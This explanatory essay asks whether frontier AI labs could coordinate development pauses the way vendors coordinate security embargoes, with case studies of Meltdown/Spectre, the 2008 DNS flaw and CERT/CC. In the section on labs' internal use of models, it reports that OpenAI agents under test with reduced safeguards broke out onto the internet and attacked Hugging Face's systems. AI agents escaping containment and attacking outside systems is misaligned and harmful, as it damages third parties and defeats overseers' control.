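# Can Competing AI Labs Coordinate Pauses the Way Vendors Coordinate Security Embargoes?

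## What an embargo is and what a pause would be

In computer security, an embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, when the companies whose products contain it publish their fixes and the details together. Competing companies routinely make such agreements. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to talk about slowing down together, and they ran into some of the same questions about who goes first, whom to trust, and what happens to a company that holds back while its rivals continue. Whether a method like the embargo could help them depends a good deal on what they would be agreeing to do or not do.

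### One flaw, three rivals

A vulnerability is a flaw in hardware or software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. The vendor is the company that makes or maintains the product. The finder is the person or team that discovers and reports the flaw, often a researcher with no connection to the vendor. The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the product that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use.

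In an invented example, three rival companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell home routers. All the routers use the same small piece of free software to unpack compressed files, though each company has altered its own copy. A university researcher notices that this software sets aside memory based on the size a file declares, without checking the actual size. A file with more data than it declares will overrun that memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can make the router run instructions hidden in it. The missing size check is the vulnerability, the malicious file is the exploit, and the patch is a new version of the router's software that adds the check.

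The researcher tells all three companies privately on the same day. Alder has a patch ready on day 10 and Birch on day 21. Cedar needs until day 56 because it still supports dozens of old models and has to test the change on each.

Suppose Alder publishes its patch on day 10. Its customers install the patch and are safe. But anyone can now compare the old and new versions of Alder's software, see that the only difference is a size check in the unpacking component, and work out what an attacker could do when the check is missing. Birch and Cedar ship the same component, so attackers who know about the flaw can target Birch's customers for 11 days and Cedar's for 46 before they have a patch to install. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, warns vendors in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that publishing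 a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' components.

If all three wait until day 56 instead, nobody learns of the flaw from a patch while a rival's customers are still unprotected. The burden falls mainly on Alder's customers, who go 46 days without a fix that Alder has already finished. Secrecy also protects nobody from an attacker who finds the flaw independently. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, gives that as the reason why a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. It is therefore fair to object that Alder's customers should not have to wait for Cedar, and equally fair to object that Cedar's customers should not suffer because Alder works faster. *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, guidance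 from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988, presents both objections and concludes that the dilemma has no single right answer.

The rivals' shared interest in a common publication date weakens over the eight weeks. Until day 10 they all fully share it, because no company has a patch and a leak would hurt all of them. From day 10 on, Alder would do better for itself by publishing, since that would protect its customers and leave the trouble to its competitors. Two things favor keeping to the common date. When the researcher first calls, none of the three knows who will finish first, so each has good reason to want a rule that protects the slowest. A company that publishes this flaw early also may not hear about the next one in time.

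Security people call the whole practice coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a vulnerability privately, the vendor fixes it, and only then does the public hear about it. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), whoever holds the secret keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Art Manion, then a technical manager at CERT/CC, told the US Senate that this was largely a solved problem with one finder and one vendor, but not with many vendors (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He was testifying after the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that the competitors Intel, AMD and Arm had worked on together in secret.

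Manion also distinguished two kinds of multi-party case. In a vertical case, one vendor writes the fix and companies further down the supply chain pass it on to their customers. In a horizontal case, many vendors must each change their own product. The router case is horizontal because each company altered its copy, so nobody can write one patch for all three. The AI companies' situation is also horizontal, because they build similar systems separately and each would have to act on its own.

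### Four things a lab could stop

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. A call for a lab to "pause" can mean different things, depending on which part of its work would stop.

The most familiar candidate for a pause is the large training run. Training a model means adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings inside it while specialised chips process vast amounts of data, and the amount of computation used, known as "compute", can be measured and limited. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the power to restrain AI, states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and use monitoring hardware to verify that chips are not doing forbidden training. They also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, since a lab with better methods can get a more dangerous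 model out of the same computation. Companies would have to write their own rules, but those rules would also govern large training runs.

A pause could also cover research that AI itself carries out. Existing models now write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026), reporting on an Anthropic publication, explained as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people driving each step. A limit could apply to the amount of research or to the tools used for it, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) covers both. A compute cap limits the percentage of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable, whether people or AI do the research. A lag limits which models may help. Under a six-month lag, a lab doing AI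 research in December could use only models about as capable as those it had trained by June. A freeze bars any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research.

Lags and freezes already extend to a third area, the lab's internal use of a new model. A lab can use a finished model on its own projects, at large scale, well before any customer sees it. That internal use can also have effects outside the lab. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal test in July 2026 of the hacking ability of some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), run with reduced safeguards. The agents broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule about public release would not have covered that test.

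Public release is the last of the four candidates and the only one that outsiders can easily see. Perez recounts that in the early summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT 5.6 model at the US government's request, under protest. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from that model and from the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. In both cases, the government dealt with a single company, rivals made no agreement, and no competitor had to act at the same time.

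The four overlap, but a rule about one can leave the others untouched. A lab that may not release a model can still use it to build the next one. Similarly, a ban on starting large training runs doesn't stop a lab from improving its methods, so its next run may produce a more capable model.

### Stopping, slowing, holding back and responding together

A coordinated pause is an agreement by several labs to stop named AI development work for the same period. The agreement also needs a trigger, which is the event or test result that obliges the parties to act, and a condition for starting again. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) summarises one such scheme, proposed by the researchers Alaga and Schuett. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, the participating labs pause development and deployment of similar models and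 hold back related research until the models meet certain safety thresholds. Like the router companies, labs don't want to be the only ones to wait. According to Fortune, Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed of development, short of a stop. The labs call this "pacing", but there is no agreed definition. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause, which means halting and later resuming, probably in a worse position, from pacing, which means choosing how fast to go. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows how to put pacing into operation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified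 capability level get developed in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Under Amodei's definition, a lab could keep training and still count as pacing, provided its safety work and the outside evaluation kept up.

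*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by having companies disclose how they use their computing power, having an independent auditor verify the figures, and then shifting compute away from research that makes models more capable. In its illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would keep training models and would sell more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, which they think would probably not be enough. The more lasting point may be that a slowdown needs an agreed measure of speed, while a pause can work with a list of forbidden activities.

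Unlike a solo slowdown, a joint one lets every lab keep its position relative to the others. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) likened the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when the drivers line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

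The difference between pausing and slowing matters because people who support one may reject the other. In November, Amodei (2026), a lab head who had called for pacing, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Yet the essay also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and such a limit could be hard to tell from a pause on the work it covers.

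A release hold is much narrower because it only delays when a finished model becomes available, and development may continue. OpenAI's wait with GPT 5.6 was a release hold, while Anthropic's withdrawal of models already in use was closer to a product recall.

Labs that discover they share a safety problem can tell each other in confidence and fix it together without stopping development. Suppose a certain way of wording a request gets past the safeguards of three labs' models. The first lab to announce its fix would reveal the trick while the other two labs' models were still vulnerable. As in the router case, an embargo would work here with hardly any change. The labs would withhold information for a few weeks, as vendors do, whereas in a pause they would stop the development work itself.

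### The parts of an embargo

The comparison became relevant in 2026 because people inside the labs began asking for something like a coordinated pause. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for US government support in developing tools to pace AI development. They argued that competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing alone. In September the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they did not define "slow", and by early December they had no binding joint agreement.

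An embargo has six parts that a pause agreement would have to copy, replace or do without. The first is a convener, who calls the parties together. In the router case this was the researcher, but it can as easily be a vendor or an outside body such as CERT/CC. The second is the circle of insiders who know the secret, and the convener must decide how many to include. Cedar has to be included because only Cedar can fix its routers, but CISA and its partners caution that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. The third is a deadline, which in the router case was day 56. The deadline for a pause might be a date or a test result, but a pause that depends on a test result can keep getting longer.

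The router companies promise one another secrecy. Labs in a pause would have to promise something else, and each would probably need to see more of its rivals' work than it does now, whereas an embargo limits what outsiders see. Enforcement in the router case is weak, because no court or contract backs day 56 and a company that breaks the embargo risks only missing the next warning. The embargo ends with a joint release, when Alder, Birch and Cedar publish their patches together and owe each other nothing further. The equivalent point in a pause would be when all the labs go back to work.

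## One embargo from start to finish: Meltdown and Spectre

The router case had three vendors and lasted eight weeks. In 2017 a real group of rivals kept a much bigger secret, a pair of flaws called Meltdown and Spectre in the processors of most of the world's computers. They kept it for seven months, and by the end thousands of people knew. Congress questioned the companies afterwards and several of the engineers gave public accounts, so there is a record of who called the parties together, who was left out and how the news leaked.

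### The flaws

A processor is much faster than main memory, so when a program reaches a fork that depends on a value still being loaded, the processor guesses which way the program will go and works ahead. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays for a while in the cache, a small, fast store. Horn (2018), a researcher on Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, described how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker gets the processor to read a forbidden value while it is guessing, and then to fetch one of two memory locations, depending on whether a single bit of that value is 0 or 1. The attacker then times a read of each location. The faster one is in the cache, which reveals the bit. On one Intel processor, Horn's program read protected memory this way at about 2,000 bytes per second.

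Horn described three variants. The two called Spectre affect chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. The third, Meltdown, mainly affects Intel chips. It lets an ordinary program read the memory of the operating system's core, the kernel, where passwords and keys may be stored. Cloud companies were especially exposed because they rent space on one machine to many customers at once.

No single company could fix the flaws. Intel could update its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but Microsoft, Apple and the developers of the free operating system Linux had to change their own software, and cloud companies then had to install all the updates. Manion told the Senate that the case was both horizontal and vertical, and that only new hardware would fully resolve most of the flaws.

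### June to December 2017: who learned, and when

Project Zero reported the two Spectre variants to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its researchers had discussed the attack now called Meltdown but thought it unlikely to work. They later tested it and, according to Horn, added it to the report before the end of July. Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, so publication would have been due at the end of August.

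The team told nobody else, including the rest of Google. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team described the report at the 2018 Black Hat security conference, according to SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). A third of the way through the email, Project Zero wrote that it had not informed Google and that "it's now your responsibility to tell anyone you need to tell". The chipmakers missed that line and assumed that Google knew, since a Google team had found the flaws. Linton's team heard in mid-July, 45 days after the report. Project Zero keeps its distance from the rest of Google to be fair to Google's competitors, because critics had accused it of tipping off its parent company.

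From June on, the chipmakers "owned the embargo", as Linton put it. According to SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), they at first dealt with each company separately, and the companies had little contact with one another. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, said that the chipmakers seldom talk to one another and don't like to share information. As a result, the joint effort did not cover web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a working browser attack.

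The Linux developers joined the embargo at about the same time. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, recalled on a conference panel that even inside Google, an engineer needed approval that was somewhat difficult to get before telling a colleague about the flaws (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*). Cook tried to make sure the kernel's maintainers knew by their late October summit, and the work sped up once they did.

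In early November the chipmakers, the researchers and a few affected vendors finally met in person, after their lawyers had negotiated an agreement to protect each company's proprietary information (SC Magazine, 2018). Paul Turner, a Google engineer who had devised a fix called Retpoline, explained it to Microsoft and others at the meeting. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response, called the meeting a turning point and was astonished that competitors would share such a fix. Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another." The companies had shared a secret for five months and had strong reasons to cooperate, but they still needed a legal agreement and an in-person meeting to start working together.

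The embargo group kept growing. Red Hat officially learned of the flaws at the end of November, and Robinson then had to push for other commercial Linux companies to be included, even though they were helping to write the fixes. Intel told at least one group of computer makers on 29 November under a nondisclosure agreement, according to a leaked memo described in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). The developers of BSD, a family of free operating systems, got about eleven days' notice.

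Meanwhile, other people were finding the same flaws. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reports that Intel replied nine days later that it already knew and that the matter was top secret, and told them what day they could talk about it. Horn lists ten outside researchers who reported the flaws before publication.

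That day was 9 January 2018, also the date of Microsoft's regular monthly patch release. According to a letter from AMD to Congress, reported by AppleInsider, Project Zero had extended its 90-day deadline after talking to the companies, first to 3 January and then to 9 January. Intel required the customers it briefed to keep the information confidential until the same date. The planned embargo was now 222 days long, about two and a half times the usual limit.

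### How the secret came out

Linux developers work in the open, where anyone can read their code and most of their emails, so they needed a public reason for the Meltdown fix that kept the flaw secret. In October the Graz researchers had published KAISER, a set of patches that separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. They had designed it against a lesser weakness that let attackers work out where in memory the kernel sits, but the same separation also blocks Meltdown. The kernel developers could therefore work on it in public and give the lesser weakness as the reason. They had no such cover for Spectre, because any mention of speculative execution would have revealed the flaw, so they prepared those fixes in private.

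Experienced readers noticed that the work was being rushed. Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, wrote on 20 December in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that people would ordinarily expect years of debate over such a fundamental change, especially one that slowed computers by an estimated 5%. But the developers had put it on a fast track, like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Ten days later, Corbet (2017) reported in *Kernel page-table isolation merged* that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, had accepted the patches very late in the development cycle. Torvalds usually resists anything that reduces performance, and Cook recalled people concluding that if Linus was happy with this, something must be terribly wrong.

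The most revealing clue came over Christmas, when AMD engineer Tom Lendacky wrote to the public kernel mailing list that AMD processors did not need the new protection, because they do not let a program's memory references, "including speculative references", reach privileged data in this way. AMD had less reason to keep the secret than the chipmakers Meltdown affected, and it had a commercial reason to speak up. According to LWN, the patches treated every x86 processor, the type both Intel and AMD make, as faulty, so AMD's customers stood to lose speed over a flaw their chips didn't have. In SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*, Jake Williams, the founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, called Lendacky's wording "either intentional or unbelievably careless".

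On New Year's Day, a software developer with a few free hours and, by their own account, no great interest in security pieced together the clues. python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) pointed to blanked-out code comments, a missing documentation file, and similar changes in Windows test versions since November. The developer also saw Amazon and Google employees on the relevant emails, and concluded that there was an embargoed hardware flaw that probably threatened the big cloud services. The developer guessed the mechanism wrong, but the mistake hardly mattered.

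The next day the technology site The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018), which quoted Lendacky's email, pointed to the word "speculative" and came close to describing Meltdown. By Wednesday 3 January researchers were posting working attack code. Google (2018) published that day, six days before the agreed date, explaining that public reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of an attack. Outsiders had worked out the secret mostly from material that insiders had made public.

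### Who had fixes ready

The largest companies were well prepared. Google announced on 3 January that it had already updated all its G Suite office applications (Treynor Sloss 2018, *What Google Cloud, G Suite and Chrome customers need to know*). Amazon told customers the same day that it had protected all but "a small single-digit percentage" of the virtual machines on its main cloud service and would finish within hours (Fortune 2018). Microsoft, which had known about the flaws for several months under a nondisclosure agreement, released Windows updates on 3 January. By 9 January it had patches for 41 of the 45 Windows editions it supported and had updated every server in its Azure cloud (Microsoft, *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*).

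Some of the fixes failed or caused new problems, and Manion gave the Senate a list. Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine, which is worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Another Windows update left some AMD computers unable to start. Some antivirus programs also stopped working, although Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers in advance, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. Manion blamed the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, the lack of lead time. It's hard to say how much six more days would have helped, since Microsoft and Intel had already been working for months. Corbet complained that the privately written Spectre patches for Linux were in poor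 shape when they came out and that some didn't fix what they were supposed to.

Smaller cloud companies began work on 3 January with no preparation. Bryan Cantrill, the technology chief at the cloud provider Joyent, said that "other folks had a six-month head start". Another provider, DigitalOcean, was still testing a fix on 19 January. At Divio, a small hosting company, engineers switched off much of their systems' functionality, leaving customers' sites online but read-only.

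The French provider Scaleway suggested to two competitors, Packet and OVH, that they pool what they knew. They set up a shared channel on the messaging service Slack, DatacenterDynamics reported. More than 25 second-tier providers eventually shared information there, according to Digital Journal, and an operations director at one of them, Linode, called the exchange "absolutely critical". Amazon later joined, as did members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu Linux teams. Within days of the disclosure, the outsiders had built the sort of open exchange that the insiders had needed five months to reach, though this was far easier with the secret already out.

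Corbet worried that such an arrangement could hurt competition, since advance notice gives the biggest cloud companies an advantage over everyone who isn't included.

### Governments, Chinese customers and Congress

No company told the US government beforehand. Intel (2018) wrote in a letter to Congress that US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC first learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January. The White House's top cybersecurity official, Rob Joyce, wrote that the National Security Agency had not known either. The late notice had at least one visible effect. US-CERT initially linked to advice that the only way to remove the flaws fully was to replace the processor, which industry experts called unfeasible. It then changed its guidance to installing patches.

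In late January the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government. Intel told the Journal that it had meant to inform the government too, but the news broke first. The story, which Fox Business carried as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, named the computer maker Lenovo and, citing a person familiar with the company, the cloud provider Alibaba. Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of the conversations, because it routinely monitors such communications. Security researchers told the Journal that there was no evidence of misuse. Alibaba called the idea that it had passed anything on "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its nondisclosure agreement. At Black Hat that August, a man in the audience who identified himself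 as one of the Lenovo people contacted said that only about a dozen employees had known, all of them in the United States.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already written to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft on 24 January. Its leaders accepted that such flaws force difficult choices between disclosure and secrecy (The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*). They asked who had proposed the embargo, and whether anyone had analysed how it might affect hospitals, energy companies and other technology firms.

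The committee published the replies on 22 February. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Google saw itself as a neutral finder and left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. AMD had accepted Google's deadlines and told nobody. Arm pointed out that it licenses designs and doesn't make chips, so it couldn't fix them itself. Intel had planned its government briefings for the last days before 9 January. Each party could reasonably think that informing the authorities was someone else's job or could be done later.

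The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on 11 July 2018, with Manion among the witnesses. Its chairman, John Thune, and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, also wrote jointly to CERT/CC. They warned that late notice to companies that need a long time to test patches before applying them "can significantly increase the risks" (Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

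### Was the secrecy right?

Intel defended itself by saying it told only those who could help. A small group developed the fixes, and a larger group of customers then tested and installed them. Intel argued that telling more people would not have sped up either step and would only have raised the chance of a leak before the fixes were ready. On critical infrastructure, it reasoned that industrial control systems mostly run their own built-in programs, which gives an attacker little opportunity to run hostile code. The company had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Linton put it more bluntly at Black Hat, saying the government was not told because "there was nothing that they could have done with this knowledge".

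Cook also argued that the embargo broke only six days early after six months, and that if it had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix.

Manion did not dispute the need for secrecy, and told the Senate that the process had been "reasonably successful". The criticism was that the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks, and had treated the ability to write a fix as the only reason to tell someone. Large operators also need advance notice so they can install the fixes, and government teams need it to give the public accurate advice on the first day. CERT/CC routinely tells more people. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of a few leaks by organisations it had notified, and none by the government's own teams.

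I think the US-CERT episode is the best evidence for Manion's side, because with some notice US-CERT would probably not have sent people to an advisory about replacing their processors. Intel's plan to brief governments shortly before 9 January also relied on the secret holding until then. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualifying governments five days' notice before publication, and the secret came out six days early, so that notice would have come a day too late. But Manion conceded that the companies faced a real difficulty, since governments are also customers and regulators, and a company that sells everywhere has to decide which of them to tell.

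Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on Cook's panel, suspected that state intelligence services had learned of the flaws at the same time as the insiders, by monitoring their channels, and that working on the fixes openly would have been the more powerful response. Nobody has shown that the services learned of the flaws that early. If they did, the embargo kept the secret from ordinary criminals and smaller cloud companies but not from the most capable attackers. Even then, the embargo probably did more good than harm, because working openly would have exposed everyone for months to an attack that The Register described as pretty easy to carry out.

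### What it cost and what it achieved

The most visible harm was lost speed, which customers would have suffered with or without the embargo. The Register initially estimated a slowdown of 5% to 30%, depending on the task and the processor. Microsoft measured single-digit percentage slowdowns on recent Windows 10 machines, expected most users of older machines running Windows 7 or 8 to notice a decrease in speed, and found a larger effect on servers.

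The embargo itself mainly harmed people outside it. Smaller cloud providers spent January catching up with larger competitors. Manion argued that the surprise also pulled defenders away from security problems that may have been more urgent, to deal with flaws that arguably got more publicity than their danger warranted. Robinson similarly said that Red Hat had rated the flaws "important", one step below critical, and patches worse ones every year. Less visibly, customers went on renting shared machines for seven months without knowing that other customers on those machines might be able to read their data, and Corbet mentioned rumours that the flaws had been for sale before disclosure.

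In return, the companies got 216 days between the first report and publication. The largest cloud services used that time to protect nearly all their customers before attackers had the details. Competitors who had been afraid to talk to one another eventually explained their fixes to each other. No chipmaker had to stop selling the affected processors or slow work on new ones, so the promise was much easier to keep than the one AI labs would make in a pause.

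Researchers had published three more variants by July 2018, and Robinson found that the companies handled them more easily because the people now knew each other. Robinson described the difference between before and after 3 January as "not night and day, but maybe dusk and dawn".

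## Who convenes a joint response and who is told

The companies that fixed Meltdown and Spectre took five months to meet as a group. Other joint responses have had a clearer convener, such as a lone researcher, a university centre, a consortium of vendors, a private mailing list or a few companies under attack. None of these conveners could order a vendor to do anything, so vendors needed some other reason to take part.

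### One researcher with a date: the DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security consultant, found a flaw in the domain name system, or DNS, while looking for a better way to stream video. DNS turns names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer asks a name server for an address, usually one run by its internet provider. If that server doesn't have the address stored, it asks other servers and then keeps the answer for a set time, from seconds to days.

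An attacker who gets a false address into that store can send everyone who relies on the server to a fake bank or email site. The attacker's forged reply has to arrive before the real one and carry the same random number as the server's question, one of about 65,000 possibilities. If an attacker can send 100 forged replies before the real one arrives, each attempt has about a 1 in 650 chance of success. After a failure, the attacker has to wait until the stored answer expires. At one attempt a day, success would take nearly two years on average.

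Kaminsky's trick removed the wait by having the attacker ask for names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com, then 2.google.com. The server has none of them stored, so every request starts a new race, and one successful forgery can redirect everything under google.com. At 100 races a second, the same attacker would succeed in about seven seconds. Kaminsky's own test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

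The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected many vendors at once. Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, the nonprofit that maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in under a minute and told Kaminsky never to describe it over a mobile phone again. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* recounts that Vixie then phoned the small community of DNS vendors and experts, insisting on landlines, and told most of them only to get on a flight to Seattle. Sixteen people met at a Microsoft office in nearby Redmond on 31 March, many without knowing why.

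They settled on a fix that Kaminsky proposed, in which a server would also vary the port it sends each question from, giving a forger a second number to guess. The chance of a correct guess fell from one in 65,000 to one in several billion, so the forgery in the example above would take roughly five days of constant attack instead of seven seconds. The change also hid the exact nature of the flaw. The group agreed to release their patches together on 8 July.

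Kaminsky had already decided to reveal everything at the Black Hat conference on 6 August. Whenever a company complained about the cost or the trouble, Vixie pointed to Kaminsky, and he later said it had been good to "light the fuse" before showing people the dynamite. As a consultant, Kaminsky could not make Microsoft or Cisco do anything, and could only ensure that the flaw would be public in August whether or not they had finished.

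The companies kept to the date but would not say what the patch fixed, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days. Many administrators resented having to change a critical system on trust, especially because the patch conflicted with some corporate firewalls. Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security publicly doubted that the announcement had much substance. Kaminsky concluded that "You can't vouch for your own bug", and on 9 July he briefed Ptacek and a few other prominent researchers on a confidential call. The call convinced them, but it also meant that more people knew the details of the flaw.

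On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at the flaw after some basic reading, including Wikipedia. A full explanation then appeared on Matasano's website. The firm quickly took it down, but copies had already spread. Ptacek said the text was meant for release after Kaminsky's talk. Attack code was public by 23 July and the first reports of possible attacks came on 28 July, according to the timeline in CircleID (2008). One early attack took over some of AT&T's servers to show a fake Google page full of the attacker's advertisements.

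Kaminsky got 13 days instead of 30. Even so, about two-thirds of the vulnerable servers had the patch within a month, although the group had expected to reach only half within a year. MIT Technology Review pointed out how much had depended on one person. Nobody is in charge of fixing the internet's basic flaws, and a finder with fewer contacts or worse intentions could have produced a very different outcome.

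### A neutral coordinator: CERT/CC

In May 2009 Kaminsky told a House subcommittee that problems like this one needed a coordinating authority. CERT/CC comes closest to that, although it has no legal power over vendors. It sells no products that compete with theirs, but it is not independent of the US government. The Department of Defense sponsors its parent institute, and CISA sponsors its reporting service.

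Vendors answer CERT/CC's messages partly because it has handled these cases for decades, and partly because it will publish anyway. It tells them that it will publish a note after 45 days or on another agreed date, and that the note will include any vendor's statement word for word. A vendor that doesn't respond can therefore expect a public note without its side of the story. These cases are mostly routine. In July 2026, for example, CERT/CC published a note on a flaw that lets attackers stall some web servers, and an Oracle engineer passed it on to a public security mailing list the same day (Coopersmith, 2026, *CERT VU#885548*).

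CERT/CC runs its cases on a web platform called VINCE, where the finder and all the vendors can discuss a case together. The Meltdown and Spectre companies did not do this at first. A vendor needs an account to see VINCE's reports, and CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes a separate inbox for messages that only the coordinators can read. The drawback is that one platform holds many companies' secrets. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18749* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, described a flaw in VINCE that let any vendor on a case download files the coordinators had not yet shared, provided it had the file's identifier.

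Some of this work has been moving into government. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026 and to require all reports to CISA to go through it after 17 November. The White House has also created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI systems discover. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage it, companies join voluntarily, and it removes duplicate reports before passing the rest to vendors. The firm advised companies to check which laws or contracts would keep what they shared confidential. Official backing also doesn't settle who has authority. The security expert Alex Stamos objected that Congress had given the coordinating role to CISA, not the Treasury, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

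Manion told the Senate that no single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-party case. CERT/CC belongs to a loose network with coordinators tied to the Japanese, Finnish and Dutch governments, and the members sometimes share information to reach more vendors. Manion suggested that the network could become more formal, but warned that government involvement might deter vendors.

### Rivals who convene themselves

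In June 2008, two weeks before the DNS patch, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Juniper Networks and Microsoft founded the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI), as Converge Digest's *New Forum Established to Address Network Security* (2008) reported. Its authority came from its members, who together made much of the equipment and software that a serious flaw would affect. They could also prepare before anyone found the next flaw. ICASI developed principles for a joint incident response plan and a standard format for security notices, and its members coordinated responses to many incidents.

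But a club of large vendors leaves out most of the industry. ICASI asked FIRST, whose membership is much broader, to set up the group that wrote the multi-party guidelines. ICASI dissolved in May 2021 and gave FIRST all its assets, partly to secure wider participation, according to Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry* (2021).

The guidelines are non-binding advice. They treat a coordinator as optional, and most useful when there are many vendors, when a vendor is hard to reach or when the parties disagree about the flaw. If several coordinators are involved, the parties should choose one to lead. Much of the advice concerns preparation. FIRST advises vendors to publish their disclosure policies, know their peers and suppliers, join vetted networks and never depend on a single contact person. It also advises everyone to avoid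 legal threats, because even the appearance of coercion discourages researchers from reporting flaws.

Linux distributors, who package the system for users, share two private mailing lists through which anyone who finds a flaw in open-source software can warn many of them at once. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may use a warning only to prepare a fix for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They may not tell their customers or the rest of their organisation, or hint at the flaw by shipping an unexplained fix. A member that leaks a warning must tell the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread. The finder must publish the details within 14 days.

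There are nine conditions for joining. An applicant must serve users outside its own organisation and must show at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a distributor that takes much longer would gain little from a week or two of warning. An applicant that only rebuilds another distributor's system needs a convincing extra argument for joining. Members must also share the work of running the lists. An established member, or a long-standing participant in the public list with no ties to the applicant, must vouch for at least one of the applicant's people.

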